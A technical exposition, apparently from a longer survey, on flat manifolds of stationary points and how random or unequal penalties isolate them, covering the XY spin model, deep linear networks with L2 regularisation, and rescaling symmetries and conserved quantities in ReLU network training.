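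These families are extremely numerous because one diagonal and its cage take up only 3L sites of an L × L lattice, and the other L² − 3L spins can point up or down in any pattern. As L grows, their energies come to fill the whole range the model allows. A similar construction works in three dimensions, and continuous families appeared in numerical checks even with antiperiodic boundaries, which remove the overall rotation in a different way.

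A flat manifold doesn't have to come from a symmetry. Turning only the diagonal leaves the energy unchanged here only because of the cage. In most configurations, the same move changes the energy, so it is not a parameter symmetry of the energy.

The flat set can also be more complicated than a smooth curve. When the diagonal spins are horizontal, as in the diagram, their rows in the Hessian contain only zeros, so the 4×4 lattice has at least four zero modes. The cage requires only that successive diagonal spins have opposite sines, so each spin can turn clockwise or anticlockwise from the horizontal, provided they all turn by the same amount. Counting each motion and its reverse as one, there are eight combinations, so eight curves of stationary points cross at this configuration. The Morse–Bott property fails there because the stationary points do not form a smooth manifold around the crossing.

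The sampling missed all this because exponentially many patterns can still be a vanishing fraction of the total. On the lattice with 24 spins along each side, the diagonal and its cage involve 72 spins, so a uniformly random up-and-down pattern matches them in a given position with probability 2⁻⁷², or about one in 5 × 10²¹. The actual sampling favoured low energies, but it faced the same kind of difficulty, which Nerattini and colleagues expect to affect unbiased numerical sampling in general.

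### A different field at every site

Fixing one spin acts at one place, while the cages can be anywhere. Nerattini and colleagues therefore propose a perturbation that acts on every spin with its own random strength hᵢ. They consider two forms:

E − Σ hᵢθᵢ and E − Σ hᵢ cos θᵢ.

A short argument shows why random strengths should work for the first form. A stationary point of the perturbed energy is a configuration where the gradient of the original energy equals the list of strengths h. Sard's theorem implies that the gradients at configurations with a singular Hessian occupy zero volume in the space of all possible h, so with probability 1 a random h is not one of these gradients.

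The cosine form physically represents a magnetic field along one axis whose strength varies from site to site. It leaves every up-and-down pattern stationary because the derivative of cos θ is zero at 0 and π. Since these patterns remain stationary, the effect of the cosine form is easy to measure.

The fields need to differ from site to site. When the diagonal spins in a member of a caged family point alternately up and down, cos θᵢ alternates between 1 and −1. The zero mode turns all L of these spins together, and to first order the fields change its eigenvalue from zero to the average of hᵢ cos θᵢ over the diagonal. If all the hᵢ are equal, this average is zero and the fields have no first-order effect. The equal springs on the two-atom molecule failed for a related reason, because the added term did not distinguish the directions it had to separate.

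Nerattini and colleagues tested the remedy in two ways. On 3×3 lattices, they used polynomial homotopy continuation, which numerically finds all the solutions of a system of polynomial equations. With at least ten random sets of fields for each form, they found no isolated singular solutions, and using an extension of the method, they found no curves of solutions. This is strong evidence, but only for very small lattices. On a lattice with 24 spins per side, too large for finding every stationary point, they imposed the cage pattern on 25,000 sampled configurations. Without the fields, every determinant was zero. With random fields of the cosine form, the rescaled determinants returned to the values of ordinary configurations, even when the fields were no larger than 10⁻⁷.

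That last result is weaker evidence about optimisation than it seems. The rescaled determinant is the determinant raised to the power 1/N, where N is the number of spins, here 576. If one eigenvalue changes from zero to 10⁻⁷, it contributes a factor of (10⁻⁷)^(1/576), or about 0.97, so it barely lowers the rescaled determinant. That may be good enough for the question about phase transitions. But Newton's method still has to divide by 10⁻⁷, which turns a gradient error of 10⁻⁸ in that direction into a step error of 0.1. A field this weak makes the stationary points mathematically isolated but barely reduces the numerical problem.

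Nerattini and colleagues mention similar results from numerical checks on other systems, including particles with the Lennard-Jones interaction, a standard model of the forces between simple atoms. At least for the XY model, removing the one known symmetry was not enough, and routine searches did not reveal this. Dhagash Mehta, one of the four physicists who did the study, later helped apply the remedy to deep linear networks by adding a squared-weight penalty with a different coefficient for each weight.

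## Deep linear networks: isolating the stationary points with unequal penalties

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. With D matrices it computes

f(x) = W_D ⋯ W₂W₁x.

Training minimises half the sum of the squared errors, ½ Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖². A single matrix could compute the same function, so the extra layers don't let the network fit more complicated data. Theorists study deep linear networks because their loss has saddles and flat manifolds, like a practical network's, but is a polynomial in the weights, which makes exact results possible.

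As in a network with two matrices, replacing W₁ by AW₁ and W₂ by W₂A⁻¹ doesn't change the network's output, and the invertible matrix A can be chosen separately for each hidden layer. Mehta and colleagues point out that this puts every stationary point with at least one non-zero weight matrix in a flat family. Their unequal penalties remove all these families. Ordinary L2 regularisation, which penalises all squared weights equally, removes only part of the symmetry.

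### The two-weight network with a penalty

With an L2 penalty, the loss of the two-weight network is

½(ab − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²), with λ > 0.

Its gradient is zero when (ab − 1)b + λa = 0 and (ab − 1)a + λb = 0. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b, then subtracting, gives λ(a² − b²) = 0, so b is either a or −a. If b = −a and a is not zero, the first equation becomes a² + 1 + λ = 0, which has no real solution. If b = a, it becomes a² = 1 − λ. For λ below 1, the stationary points are therefore the origin, which is still a saddle, and two minima at

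a = b = ±√(1 − λ).

The hyperbola of minima has shrunk to two points. The Hessian at both has rows (1, 1 − 2λ) and (1 − 2λ, 1), with eigenvalues 2 − 2λ in the direction (1, 1) and 2λ in the direction (1, −1), the former zero mode. But the network no longer fits the data exactly, because the product of its weights is 1 − λ instead of 1.

A smaller λ reduces this bias but leaves the former valley flatter. With λ = 0.01, the product is 0.99 and the eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.02. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 shrinks a small displacement across the valley by 99% in one step, but a displacement along it by only 1%. Reducing the displacement along the valley a hundredfold takes about 460 steps.

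The two minima have the same curvatures, whereas without a penalty the largest curvature varied without limit along the hyperbola. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, prove that for a product of any number of single weights, every global minimum of the L2-penalised loss has the same Hessian eigenvalues, for all but two values of the target.

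### Where a weak penalty puts the stationary points

The minima at a = b illustrate a general rule. Suppose that the loss L has a continuous symmetry with generator v, and add a penalty εR. At a stationary point of the sum, ∇L + ε∇R = 0. Taking the dot product with v removes the first term, because ∇L · v = 0 at all weights. What remains is

∇R · v = 0.

So for any ε, the penalty is stationary along the orbit at every stationary point of the penalised loss. If the stationary point converges as ε goes to zero, its limit lies on the flat manifold of stationary points of L, at a point where the penalty is stationary along the orbit. On the hyperbola, a² + b² is smallest where a and b are equal. If a and b have different coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, the condition becomes λ₁a² = λ₂b², so the coefficients determine which points of the hyperbola can be such limits.

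The converse needs more conditions. If the flat manifold has the Morse–Bott property, and the penalty restricted to it has a stationary point whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, the implicit function theorem gives exactly one stationary point of the penalised loss nearby for each small ε. The index of this new point is the index of the manifold plus the index of the restricted penalty at its stationary point. A flat manifold of minima therefore produces a minimum near each such minimum of the restricted penalty, and a saddle near each such maximum or saddle.

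The rule also gives the new curvature, which is ε times the second derivative of the penalty with respect to distance along the manifold. On the hyperbola we can write a = eᵗ and b = e⁻ᵗ, so that ½(a² + b²) = cosh 2t. The second derivative with respect to t is 4 at t = 0. The point moves at speed √2 there, so we divide by the speed squared, which is 2, and the curvature is 2λ, as before.

A penalty that is constant along the orbit cannot isolate the stationary points on it. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) compares two penalties on a two-layer network. The first is the sum of the squared weights, and the second is the sum of the squared entries of the product W₂W₁, which is the same for all equivalent weights. In the two-weight case, the second penalty only moves the hyperbola closer to the origin, so the stationary points on it are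 still not isolated.

Mehta and colleagues also prove two results about deep linear networks in which each weight has its own penalty coefficient. As the coefficients shrink to zero together, each stationary point of the penalised loss either converges to a stationary set of the original loss or moves off to infinity. At least one converges to a global minimum of the original loss.

### Why equal coefficients leave rotations

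A hidden layer with k units has k² generators, since every k×k matrix B starts a motion that changes W₁ by BW₁ and W₂ by −W₂B. Under this motion, the L2 penalty ½λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) changes at the rate

λ trace[B(W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂)].

At a stationary point this must be zero for every B, so W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. W₁ and W₂ must therefore have the same singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) derives the corresponding balance between successive layers at any depth.

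The matrix in round brackets is symmetric, so the trace of its product with an antisymmetric B (one for which Bᵀ = −B) is zero whether or not the layers balance. The antisymmetric matrices generate rotations of the hidden layer. The penalty does not constrain any of the k(k − 1)/2 independent ones, because rotating the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ preserves the sum of their squares. The penalty removes the other k(k + 1)/2 flat directions, which stretch the hidden layer.

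Kunin, Bloom and colleagues analyze a linear autoencoder, a two-layer network trained to reproduce its input through a narrow hidden layer. With 20 hidden units, a minimum that uses all of them has 400 flat directions without a penalty and 190 with one. The manifolds that remain under the penalty have the Morse–Bott property, so the 190 directions with zero eigenvalues are all tangent to families of equivalent solutions.

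Partially breaking the symmetry lets us recover the principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Without a penalty, the autoencoder finds the subspace that contains most of the data's variance, but the individual columns of W₂ have no particular meaning. With the penalty, the left singular vectors of W₂ are the principal directions. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change these vectors, so a singular value decomposition of W₂ recovers them from any of the equivalent minima.

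Giving each layer its own penalty coefficient does not isolate the stationary points, because a rotation preserves the sum of squared weights in each layer separately. Chen and colleagues' formula for all the stationary points therefore contains an arbitrary rotation between every two successive layers.

Ordinary L2 was enough to break the continuous symmetry in earlier experiments with tanh units, which do not have the rotations of linear units. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied networks with one layer of tanh units that learned the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The symmetry in these networks was the equal shift of all output biases, which a penalty with equal coefficients breaks if it includes the biases. As in the networks of Ballard and colleagues, zero eigenvalues from continuous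 symmetries appeared only when the penalty left out the biases.

### A circle of minima

Mehta and colleagues give a small example of a family that survives ordinary L2. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has three data points. The inputs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the targets are (1, 1), (2, −3) and (3, 2). (The paper labels both data matrices X, but the second must be Y.)

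All the inputs lie on one line, and least squares gives the best output for the input (s, s) as (s, s/14). The eight weights therefore have to satisfy only two equations, and the minima without a penalty form a six-dimensional set. With the penalty λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), Mehta and colleagues find minima of the form

W₁ = rows (a, a) and (γ, γ),
W₂ = √(2/197) × rows (14a, 14γ) and (a, γ),

where

a² + γ² = √394/56 − λ/28.

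This is the equation of a circle with a radius of about 0.565 at λ = 1. Increasing λ shrinks the circle without breaking it up, until it becomes a point at λ of about 9.92. Here a and γ give the shares of the signal that pass through the two hidden units, and a rotation changes these shares without changing the output or the penalty.

A slightly larger penalty on one of the hidden units breaks the circle. Suppose we add ½δ times the sum of the squared weights into and out of the second unit. On the circle this term equals 2δγ², which is smallest where γ = 0 and largest where a = 0. By the weak-penalty rule, two minima and two saddles replace the circle. At the minima, the whole signal passes through the unit with the smaller penalty. To first order in δ, the curvature along the circle is δ at the minima and −δ at the saddles, so its magnitude equals the difference between the two units' penalty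 coefficients. The unequal springs on the two-atom molecule worked in the same way.

### One coefficient per hidden unit, or one per weight

Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, apply this idea to the whole hidden layer by giving each hidden unit its own coefficient for both its incoming and outgoing weights. If the coefficients are all different and smaller than the variances of the leading principal directions, the stationary points are isolated. At the global minima, each unit represents one principal direction, and the unit with the smallest coefficient takes the direction with the largest variance. The only remaining freedom is to flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together.

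The theorem assumes that the leading principal directions have different variances. If the data vary equally in all directions, rotating the inputs and outputs together leaves the loss unchanged. That rotation multiplies W₁ on the right and W₂ on the left, which preserves each hidden unit's sum of squared weights, so a flat manifold remains. This manifold comes from the data, so analyzing the architecture alone would not reveal it.

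The generalised L2 penalty of Mehta and colleagues gives every weight its own coefficient. This breaks symmetries that come from the data as well as those of the network, without anyone having to list them first. To keep a single setting to tune, they suggest making each coefficient the sum of a common λ and its own small random number, drawn only once.

The table lists the number of flat directions at a typical minimum of a linear autoencoder with 20 hidden units, for data with a different variance in each principal direction.

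| Squared penalty | Remaining symmetry of the hidden layer | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| None | All invertible matrices | 400 |
| On the product W₂W₁ | All invertible matrices | 400 |
| Equal coefficients | Rotations and reflections | 190 |
| One coefficient per layer | Rotations and reflections | 190 |
| One coefficient per hidden unit | Sign changes | 0 |
| One coefficient per weight | Sign changes | 0 for almost all coefficients |

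The sign changes remain because each penalty depends only on squares. Centring each penalty on a random nonzero value would remove them too.

### Why random coefficients work

Let w₁, …, w_n be all the weights in the network, and let the penalty be ½ Σ cⱼwⱼ². Mehta and colleagues prove that for almost all choices of the coefficients cⱼ, every stationary point without zero weights is isolated and has a non-singular Hessian. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of coefficients, so the result holds with probability 1 for random coefficients.

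Their proof uses a version of Sard's theorem for equations with parameters, but the ordinary version is enough if we solve for the coefficients. At a stationary point, the derivative of the loss with respect to wⱼ, plus cⱼwⱼ, is zero. If no weight is zero, then

cⱼ = −(∂L/∂wⱼ)/wⱼ for every j.

This formula defines a map from weights to coefficients. For given coefficients c, the stationary points without zero weights are exactly the points that the map sends to c. Differentiating the map gives

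−diag(1/w) [H + diag(c)],

where H is the Hessian of the original loss and diag makes a diagonal matrix from a list of numbers. The matrix in square brackets is the Hessian of the penalised loss. The derivative of the map is therefore singular exactly where the penalised Hessian is singular. By Sard's theorem, the images of such points fill zero volume. For any other choice of c, every stationary point without zero weights has a non-singular Hessian, and by the inverse function theorem it is isolated.

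The proof works for any smooth loss, whatever its symmetries. Equal coefficients do not contradict the result, because the lists in which all n coefficients are equal form a line, which has zero volume when n is at least 2.

The printed formulas are slightly inconsistent. Mehta and colleagues multiply each weight by its coefficient λⱼ before squaring it, so the penalty is ½λⱼ²wⱼ² and its derivative is λⱼ²wⱼ, but their gradient contains λⱼwⱼ. The argument still holds, because cⱼ can stand for either λⱼ or λⱼ², and a set of positive coefficients has zero volume exactly when the set of their squares does.

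### Stationary points with zero weights

Many stationary points have some weights equal to zero. The origin is always one of them for a deep linear network, and a solution may also leave a hidden unit unused. If wⱼ is zero, the coefficient cⱼ drops out of the stationarity condition, and the formula for cⱼ divides by zero.

Mehta and colleagues treat these cases in another theorem by fixing which weights are zero and repeating the argument for the rest. The theorem states that the resulting solutions are isolated and non-singular, but the proof shows only that the part of the Hessian for the non-zero weights is non-singular. This is still enough to show that the solutions are isolated. The gradient equations are polynomials, so there are finitely many isolated solutions with a given pattern of zeros. There are also finitely many patterns, so the full set of solutions is finite and each one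 is isolated.

The rest of the proof uses the coefficients of the zero weights. These coefficients do not affect where the solutions with a given pattern are, but they appear on the diagonal of the Hessian. At each solution, the determinant of the full Hessian is therefore a polynomial in these coefficients. The term containing the product of all of them is multiplied by the determinant of the non-zero weights' part of the Hessian. That determinant is not zero, so the polynomial is not identically zero and vanishes only on a set of zero volume. Since there are finitely many solutions, the full Hessian is non-singular at all of them for almost all choices of the coefficients.

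Exceptions do occur, for example at the origin of the two-weight network. With coefficients c₁ and c₂, the Hessian there has rows (c₁, −1) and (−1, c₂), so it is singular whenever c₁c₂ = 1. If the coefficients are equal, this happens at λ = 1, where the two minima merge with the saddle. The origin is still isolated, but the loss along the line a = b is ½ + ½a⁴, which has zero curvature at its minimum.

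### Counting the stationary points

Once the stationary points are isolated, we can find and count them all. For a network with two weight matrices, each gradient equation is a cubic polynomial, so n weights give at most 3ⁿ solutions, or 6,561 for n = 8. This bound includes complex solutions, which have no meaning as weights but make the method of finding the points reliable.

Mehta and colleagues use polynomial homotopy continuation. In its simplest form, this method starts from equations with known solutions, such as wⱼ³ = 1, and gradually deforms them into the gradient equations while a program follows every solution. Real solutions can meet and become complex during the deformation, so the program has to follow the complex ones too and pick out the real ones at the end.

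The first test uses the network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs that had an isolated saddle, a curve of saddles and a curve of minima. With an equal penalty of λ = 0.01, 13 isolated stationary points remain. Five are real, of which two are global minima and three are saddles. The weak-penalty rule explains these numbers. Along each curve, the sum of squared weights is stationary where the two layers have equal size, which happens at one positive and one negative value of α, the factor that multiplies the first layer. Calculated from the published weights, α is about ±0.64 for the minima and ±0.05 for two of the saddles, and the third saddle is the origin. Equal coefficients are enough for this network because a single hidden unit has no rotations.

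For larger networks, Mehta and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per setting, with data from a normal distribution and a random penalty coefficient for each weight. The table gives some of the counts for coefficients between 0 and 1.

| Layer widths | Weights | Data points | Complex solutions | Most real solutions in a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 1 | 33 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 to 20 | 225 | 29 |
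| 3, 2, 3 | 12 | 5 | 2,537 | 73 |

The counts are far below the general limits. For the system with 225 solutions, the general limit is 6,561, and a sharper bound that accounts for which terms appear in the equations is 1,024. The highest index among the real solutions of the eight-weight network was 4.

Bharadwaj and Hoşten (2023), in *Complex Critical Points of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, repeated the count with different software. They again found 225 complex solutions for the eight-weight network with two data points, and at most 25 real ones in 100 samples. For a single data point, they prove that the weights into a hidden unit are all zero in a solution exactly when the weights out of it are all zero. They conjecture that this holds for any number of data points, and their calculations with two agree.

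The pattern explains the total of 225 solutions. Both hidden units are active in 192 of them. If one unit is off, the other forms a network with a single hidden unit, which has 16 non-zero solutions. Either unit can be off, so these 16 count twice. Adding the origin gives 192 + 16 + 16 + 1 = 225.

Larger penalties leave fewer real solutions. Mehta and colleagues found that the average number of real solutions fell as they widened the range from which they drew the coefficients, although they state the reverse in their closing discussion. The two-weight network follows the measured trend, with three real stationary points for λ below 1 and one for λ above 1. As the range shrank to zero, the average number stabilized, but the Hessians became closer to singular.

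### Local minima that are not global

Without a penalty, every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared-error loss is a global minimum. Several papers prove versions of this result. Adding a penalty can create local minima that are not global, either because the network is deep or because the penalty coefficients differ.

The effect of depth is visible with three weights and equal coefficients:

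½(abc − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + b² + c²).

Without the penalty, the global minima form the surface abc = 1. The saddles form three lines, each with two weights equal to zero and the third free. The lines meet at the origin, where the Hessian is zero. *The Landscape of Multi-Layer Linear Neural Network* (Yang, 2021) describes these components for a chain of any length.

On each line the penalty is stationary only at the origin, so by the general rule no other point on the line can stay stationary. The Hessian at the origin is now λ times the identity matrix, so the origin has become a local minimum, however small λ is. With λ = 0.01, its loss is 0.5, whereas the best loss is about 0.015, at a = b = c ≈ 0.997 and the three other points given by changing the signs of two weights.

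The false minimum is very shallow for small λ. The nearest saddle is at about a = b = c = 0.01, and its loss exceeds the loss at the origin by only 0.0000005. A typical starting point lies well outside this basin. But if all weights start below 0.01 in size, gradient descent leads to the origin, where the network outputs zero for every input.

When λ exceeds about 0.397, the origin changes from a false solution to the global minimum. At that threshold, it has the same loss as the minima with product ½, so the best product jumps from ½ to 0. With two weights, the best product instead falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as λ increases. Kamber and Parhi derive the threshold for any depth. For products of matrices, they show that the best product is unique for almost all targets, even though rotations leave the individual layers undetermined.

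Chen and colleagues completely classify the stationary points of such matrix products, with one penalty coefficient per layer. For two matrices, every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle with at least one negative eigenvalue, a result they take from earlier work. For three or more, they give exact conditions for local minima that are not global, and for saddles without negative eigenvalues, which appear only at special values of the coefficients. *How regularization affects the critical points in linear networks* (2017) had already shown, for a model with continuous depth, that regularisation limits the number and type of stationary points.

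Unequal coefficients can create false minima even with two matrices. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs that has to copy its input, and suppose that the inputs vary equally and independently. The loss is zero whenever W₂ is the inverse of W₁. Now add a weak penalty, ½ε times the squared weights, with these coefficients:

- first layer: rows (2, 1) and (1, 2),
- second layer: rows (2, 9) and (9, 2).

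One solution, with a penalty of 4ε, sets W₁ and W₂ to the identity matrix, so the first input goes through the first hidden unit and the second input through the second. Another solution sends each input through the other hidden unit, using off-diagonal weights of √3 in the first layer and 1/√3 in the second, and has a penalty of 6ε.

Both are local minima of the penalty among the zero-loss solutions. Near the first, adding small off-diagonal entries x and y to W₁ raises the penalty by ε[5(x² + y²) + 4xy]. Near the second, adding small diagonal entries x and y raises it by ε[(10/9)(x² + y²) + 2xy]. Both expressions are positive unless x = y = 0. Changes to the non-zero entries also raise the penalty. By the weak-penalty rule, the loss has isolated local minima near both solutions, and only the first kind can be global. With equal coefficients, swapping the hidden units would not change the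 penalty.

Mehta and colleagues found such minima in their random samples. One network with three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs had local minima with losses of 7.137 and 7.168. These losses differ by only 0.4%, so the worse solution would probably work nearly as well. In the 13,000 samples with one hidden layer and a single data point, every local minimum was global.

Using one penalty coefficient per hidden unit avoids the problem for linear autoencoders. Bao and colleagues prove that all local minima are global under this penalty, as long as the leading variances differ from one another and exceed the coefficients. The penalty is therefore a better choice than fully random coefficients when the only symmetry to remove is the rotation of the hidden layer.

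### Slow progress along the former flat directions

Gradient descent can be slow to reach a minimum even when that minimum is isolated. In the autoencoders that Bao and colleagues study, gradient descent first finds the right subspace quickly. It then turns the hidden units towards the principal directions very slowly, because the loss slopes only slightly along what used to be a circle of minima. The reconstruction error barely changes during this second stage, so you can't tell from the usual training curves that the weights are still far from the minimum.

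The Hessian's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, limits how fast gradient descent can converge. If the leading variances are k, k − 1, …, 1, the condition number is at least (k − 1)³(k − 2)/k, which is about 38 for 5 hidden units and 6,200 for 20. This bound assumes the best possible penalty coefficients, and choosing those requires knowing the variances in advance.

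Experiments agree with the analysis. On images of handwritten digits, with 20 hidden units, gradient descent with momentum was slow to align the units with the principal directions, and Adam was faster. On synthetic data with 1,000 inputs, the penalised network failed to reach moderate alignment within 50,000 epochs once the hidden layer was large enough, even with Adam.

Weak penalties caused similar trouble in the XOR networks, where the penalty coefficients went down to 10⁻⁶. In one case a minimum and the neighbouring saddle differed in loss by only about 10⁻¹¹, and the searches needed tighter convergence criteria to tell such points apart.

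Bao and colleagues get faster alignment by changing the optimiser rather than the loss. At each step, they add a small rotation of the hidden layer to the gradient step of the unpenalised loss. They compute the rotation from the correlations between the hidden units, so that it drives those correlations towards zero and orders the units by variance. In the limit of small steps, the rotation leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. No loss function has this combined update as its gradient. On both datasets, the method aligned the units faster than the penalty did under gradient descent with momentum, and it scaled much better to large hidden layers. Like projection and eigenvalue shifting in chemistry, it requires knowing the symmetry in advance, whereas a random penalty on every weight does not.

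## ReLU networks: the rescaling symmetry during training

Putting a nonlinear function between the layers of a deep linear network removes most of its continuous symmetry. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(z, 0) for input z. A linear hidden layer with k units has k² symmetry generators, but a ReLU layer keeps only k, one rescaling for each unit.

When the training steps are infinitely small, training keeps one function of the weights constant for each rescaling symmetry. In practice, the step size, weight decay and the random choice of training examples change the value of this function, and so affect where on the flat manifold training ends. The curvature of the loss varies along the manifold, which has led to a long dispute about whether flat minima generalise better.

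### One rescaling for each hidden unit

For any positive number c, max(cz, 0) equals c max(z, 0). So multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights w and bias b by c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights u by c cancels the change. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives this rescaling for networks of any depth, with a separate factor for every hidden unit. The factor has to be positive, because max(−z, 0) is not −max(z, 0). Mixing two units doesn't work either, because the ReLU of a sum is not generally the sum of the ReLUs.

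The generator for one unit is

v = (w, b, −u),

with zeros for all the other weights in the network. At a stationary point, v is a zero mode unless all of the unit's weights are zero. This assumes that the loss has second derivatives there, which can fail if a unit's input is exactly zero for some training example, where the ReLU has a kink.

A network with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output has 6 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 13 weights, including biases. The three rescaling generators involve different weights, so they are independent, and a typical stationary point has at least three zero modes. Adding a second hidden layer of three units would give the network 25 weights and six rescalings.

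For hidden layers wider than both the input and the output, Zhao and colleagues give the orbit dimension as the larger of the input and output widths. This is too low for typical weights. With one input, one output and three hidden units, each unit's two weights can move along their own hyperbola, so the orbit has three dimensions rather than the one their formula gives.

A ReLU network can also have more zero modes than rescaling symmetries. Suppose the two-weight network has a ReLU unit and its input is 1, so it outputs b max(a, 0). For positive a, the loss is the same as in the linear case. For negative a, the output is always zero, so the loss is ½ and every point is stationary. The Hessian has two zero modes there, but the network has only one rescaling symmetry. The examples below use positive a.

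### A conserved quantity for each unit

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The weights move with velocity −∇L. For one hidden unit, let

C = ‖w‖² + b² − ‖u‖²,

the squared size of what comes in minus the squared size of what goes out. The gradient of C is 2v, twice the generator, so C changes at the rate −2v · ∇L. By the gradient identity this is zero, and C keeps its initial value throughout training. Kunin and colleagues compare this result to Noether's theorem, which connects the symmetries of physical systems to conserved quantities such as energy and momentum.

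The argument works only if the generator is the gradient of some function. Rotation generators such as (−y, x) are not gradients, which is why a linear layer doesn't have a conserved quantity for each of its k² generators. According to Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, who draw on earlier work by Marcotte and colleagues, the quantities C form a complete set for two-layer ReLU networks, meaning that no other independent function of the weights stays constant for all datasets.

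In the two-weight network, C = a² − b². Gradient flow from (2, 1) keeps C = 3, and the only point with that value on the positive branch of ab = 1 is about (1.82, 0.55). The largest curvature at a minimum is a² + b², which equals √(C² + 4) when ab = 1 and so depends only on C. It is about 3.61 for a start at (2, 1) and 2 for any start with a = b. To end at (10, 0.1), gradient flow would have to start with C = 99.99.

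Zhao and colleagues use conserved quantities as coordinates along the flat manifold. Rescaling a unit by eᵗ changes C to e²ᵗ(‖w‖² + b²) − e⁻²ᵗ‖u‖². If neither (w, b) nor u is zero, this increases strictly from −∞ to ∞ with t, so each value of C occurs exactly once. The k values of C for a layer therefore specify one point on a given orbit, but they don't determine which orbit it is. Zhao and colleagues also find that gradient flow from common random initialisations reaches only a small part of the set of global minima.

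### What a finite step changes

Gradient descent with a step size η only approximately conserves C. In the two-weight network, with r = ab − 1, one step gives

a′ = a − ηrb and b′ = b − ηra.

When we square these and subtract, the terms containing 2ηrab cancel, leaving

a′² − b′² = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

For example, the step of size 0.1 from (2, 1) to (1.9, 0.8) reduces C from 3 to 2.97. By the time training has converged, C is about 2.96. If we halve the step size, each step changes C by a quarter as much, but training takes about twice as many steps, so the total change in C roughly halves.

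For a general ReLU unit, one step changes C by

η²(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²),

where g_in is the gradient with respect to the incoming weights and bias, and g_out the gradient with respect to the outgoing weights. The sign depends on the gradients and so on the data. In the two-weight network the smaller weight always has the larger gradient, which moves the weights towards balance, but Kunin and colleagues point out that there is no such guarantee in general.

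We can also describe the effect of finite steps as a change to the loss. To leading order, gradient descent follows gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, use this expression to work out which symmetries remain. Rotations of the weights are still symmetries because they preserve the length of the gradient, which rescalings generally don't. Unlike an L2 penalty, the extra term is zero at every stationary point of L, so the whole hyperbola stays stationary and C stops changing once the gradient vanishes.

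Large steps have a bigger effect because the weights keep bouncing across the valley, so r doesn't settle to zero and C continues to shrink. The bouncing can stop once the largest curvature, √(C² + 4), is at most 2/η, which means

|C| ≤ 2√(1/η² − 1).

For η = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.97. In three simulated runs with step sizes between 0.90 and 0.96, Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis found that C ended at this limit, so the weights never reached balance. But in their ReLU networks, which had four inputs and three hidden units, C drifted up for some units and down for others. Their formula for the drift assumes that the bouncing doesn't switch any unit on or off for any training example, but this assumption failed within ten steps in the simulations.

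### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For ordinary gradient descent it is the same as an L2 penalty. Under gradient flow with coefficient λ, every weight gains a velocity of −λ times itself, so

dC/dt = −2λC.

C therefore decays exponentially, and C = 0 at every stationary point. Each unit's incoming and outgoing weights then have equal sums of squares. This agrees with the weak-penalty rule, and the former zero mode again gets a curvature of about 2λ.

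Unlike a linear layer, a ReLU layer has no rotational symmetry for general data, so ordinary L2 regularization breaks all of its continuous symmetry. But if two units are active on exactly the same training examples, they act like linear units on those examples, and a small rotation between them changes neither the loss nor the L2 penalty.

### Minibatch noise

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of training examples. The rescaling symmetry holds for each example separately, so the batch gradient is also perpendicular to the generator. This means that we can put the batch gradient ĝ into the earlier formula. With weight decay included, one step of SGD gives

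C′ = (1 − ηλ)²C + η²(‖ĝ_in‖² − ‖ĝ_out‖²).

On average, the squared length of a batch gradient is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance of the noise. At a minimum, the true gradient is zero but the variance usually isn't, so SGD keeps moving the weights along the orbit after the loss has stopped falling. The noise has no component along the orbit, so it causes this movement through the small second-order error of each straight step, which has a consistent direction.

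Ziyin, Wang and colleagues show in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) that this drift has a unique equilibrium on each orbit. For one ReLU unit, multiplying the incoming weights by c divides their gradient by c and multiplies the gradient of the outgoing weights by c. As c grows, the noise on the incoming side falls and the noise on the outgoing side rises, so they are equal at exactly one value of c. C grows when the incoming side is noisier and shrinks when the outgoing side is noisier, until the two noise levels match.

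In the two-weight network, suppose the target is 1 plus random noise with standard deviation 0.5. Near the hyperbola, a step on a single example multiplies C by 1 − 0.25η² on average, if we ignore small fluctuations of ab. With η = 0.1, C halves in about 280 steps. Averaging over batches of ten examples reduces the noise variance tenfold, so C takes about 2,800 steps to halve.

SGD and weight decay both lead to a² = b² here, but their equilibria generally differ. If a ReLU unit without a bias has 100 independent, normally distributed inputs and one output, and the only remaining errors come from random noise in the targets, then the noise in the gradient is proportional to 100u² for the incoming weights w and to ‖w‖² for the outgoing weight u. SGD therefore settles where the norm of the incoming weights is ten times the size of the outgoing weight, whereas weight decay would make the two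 equal.

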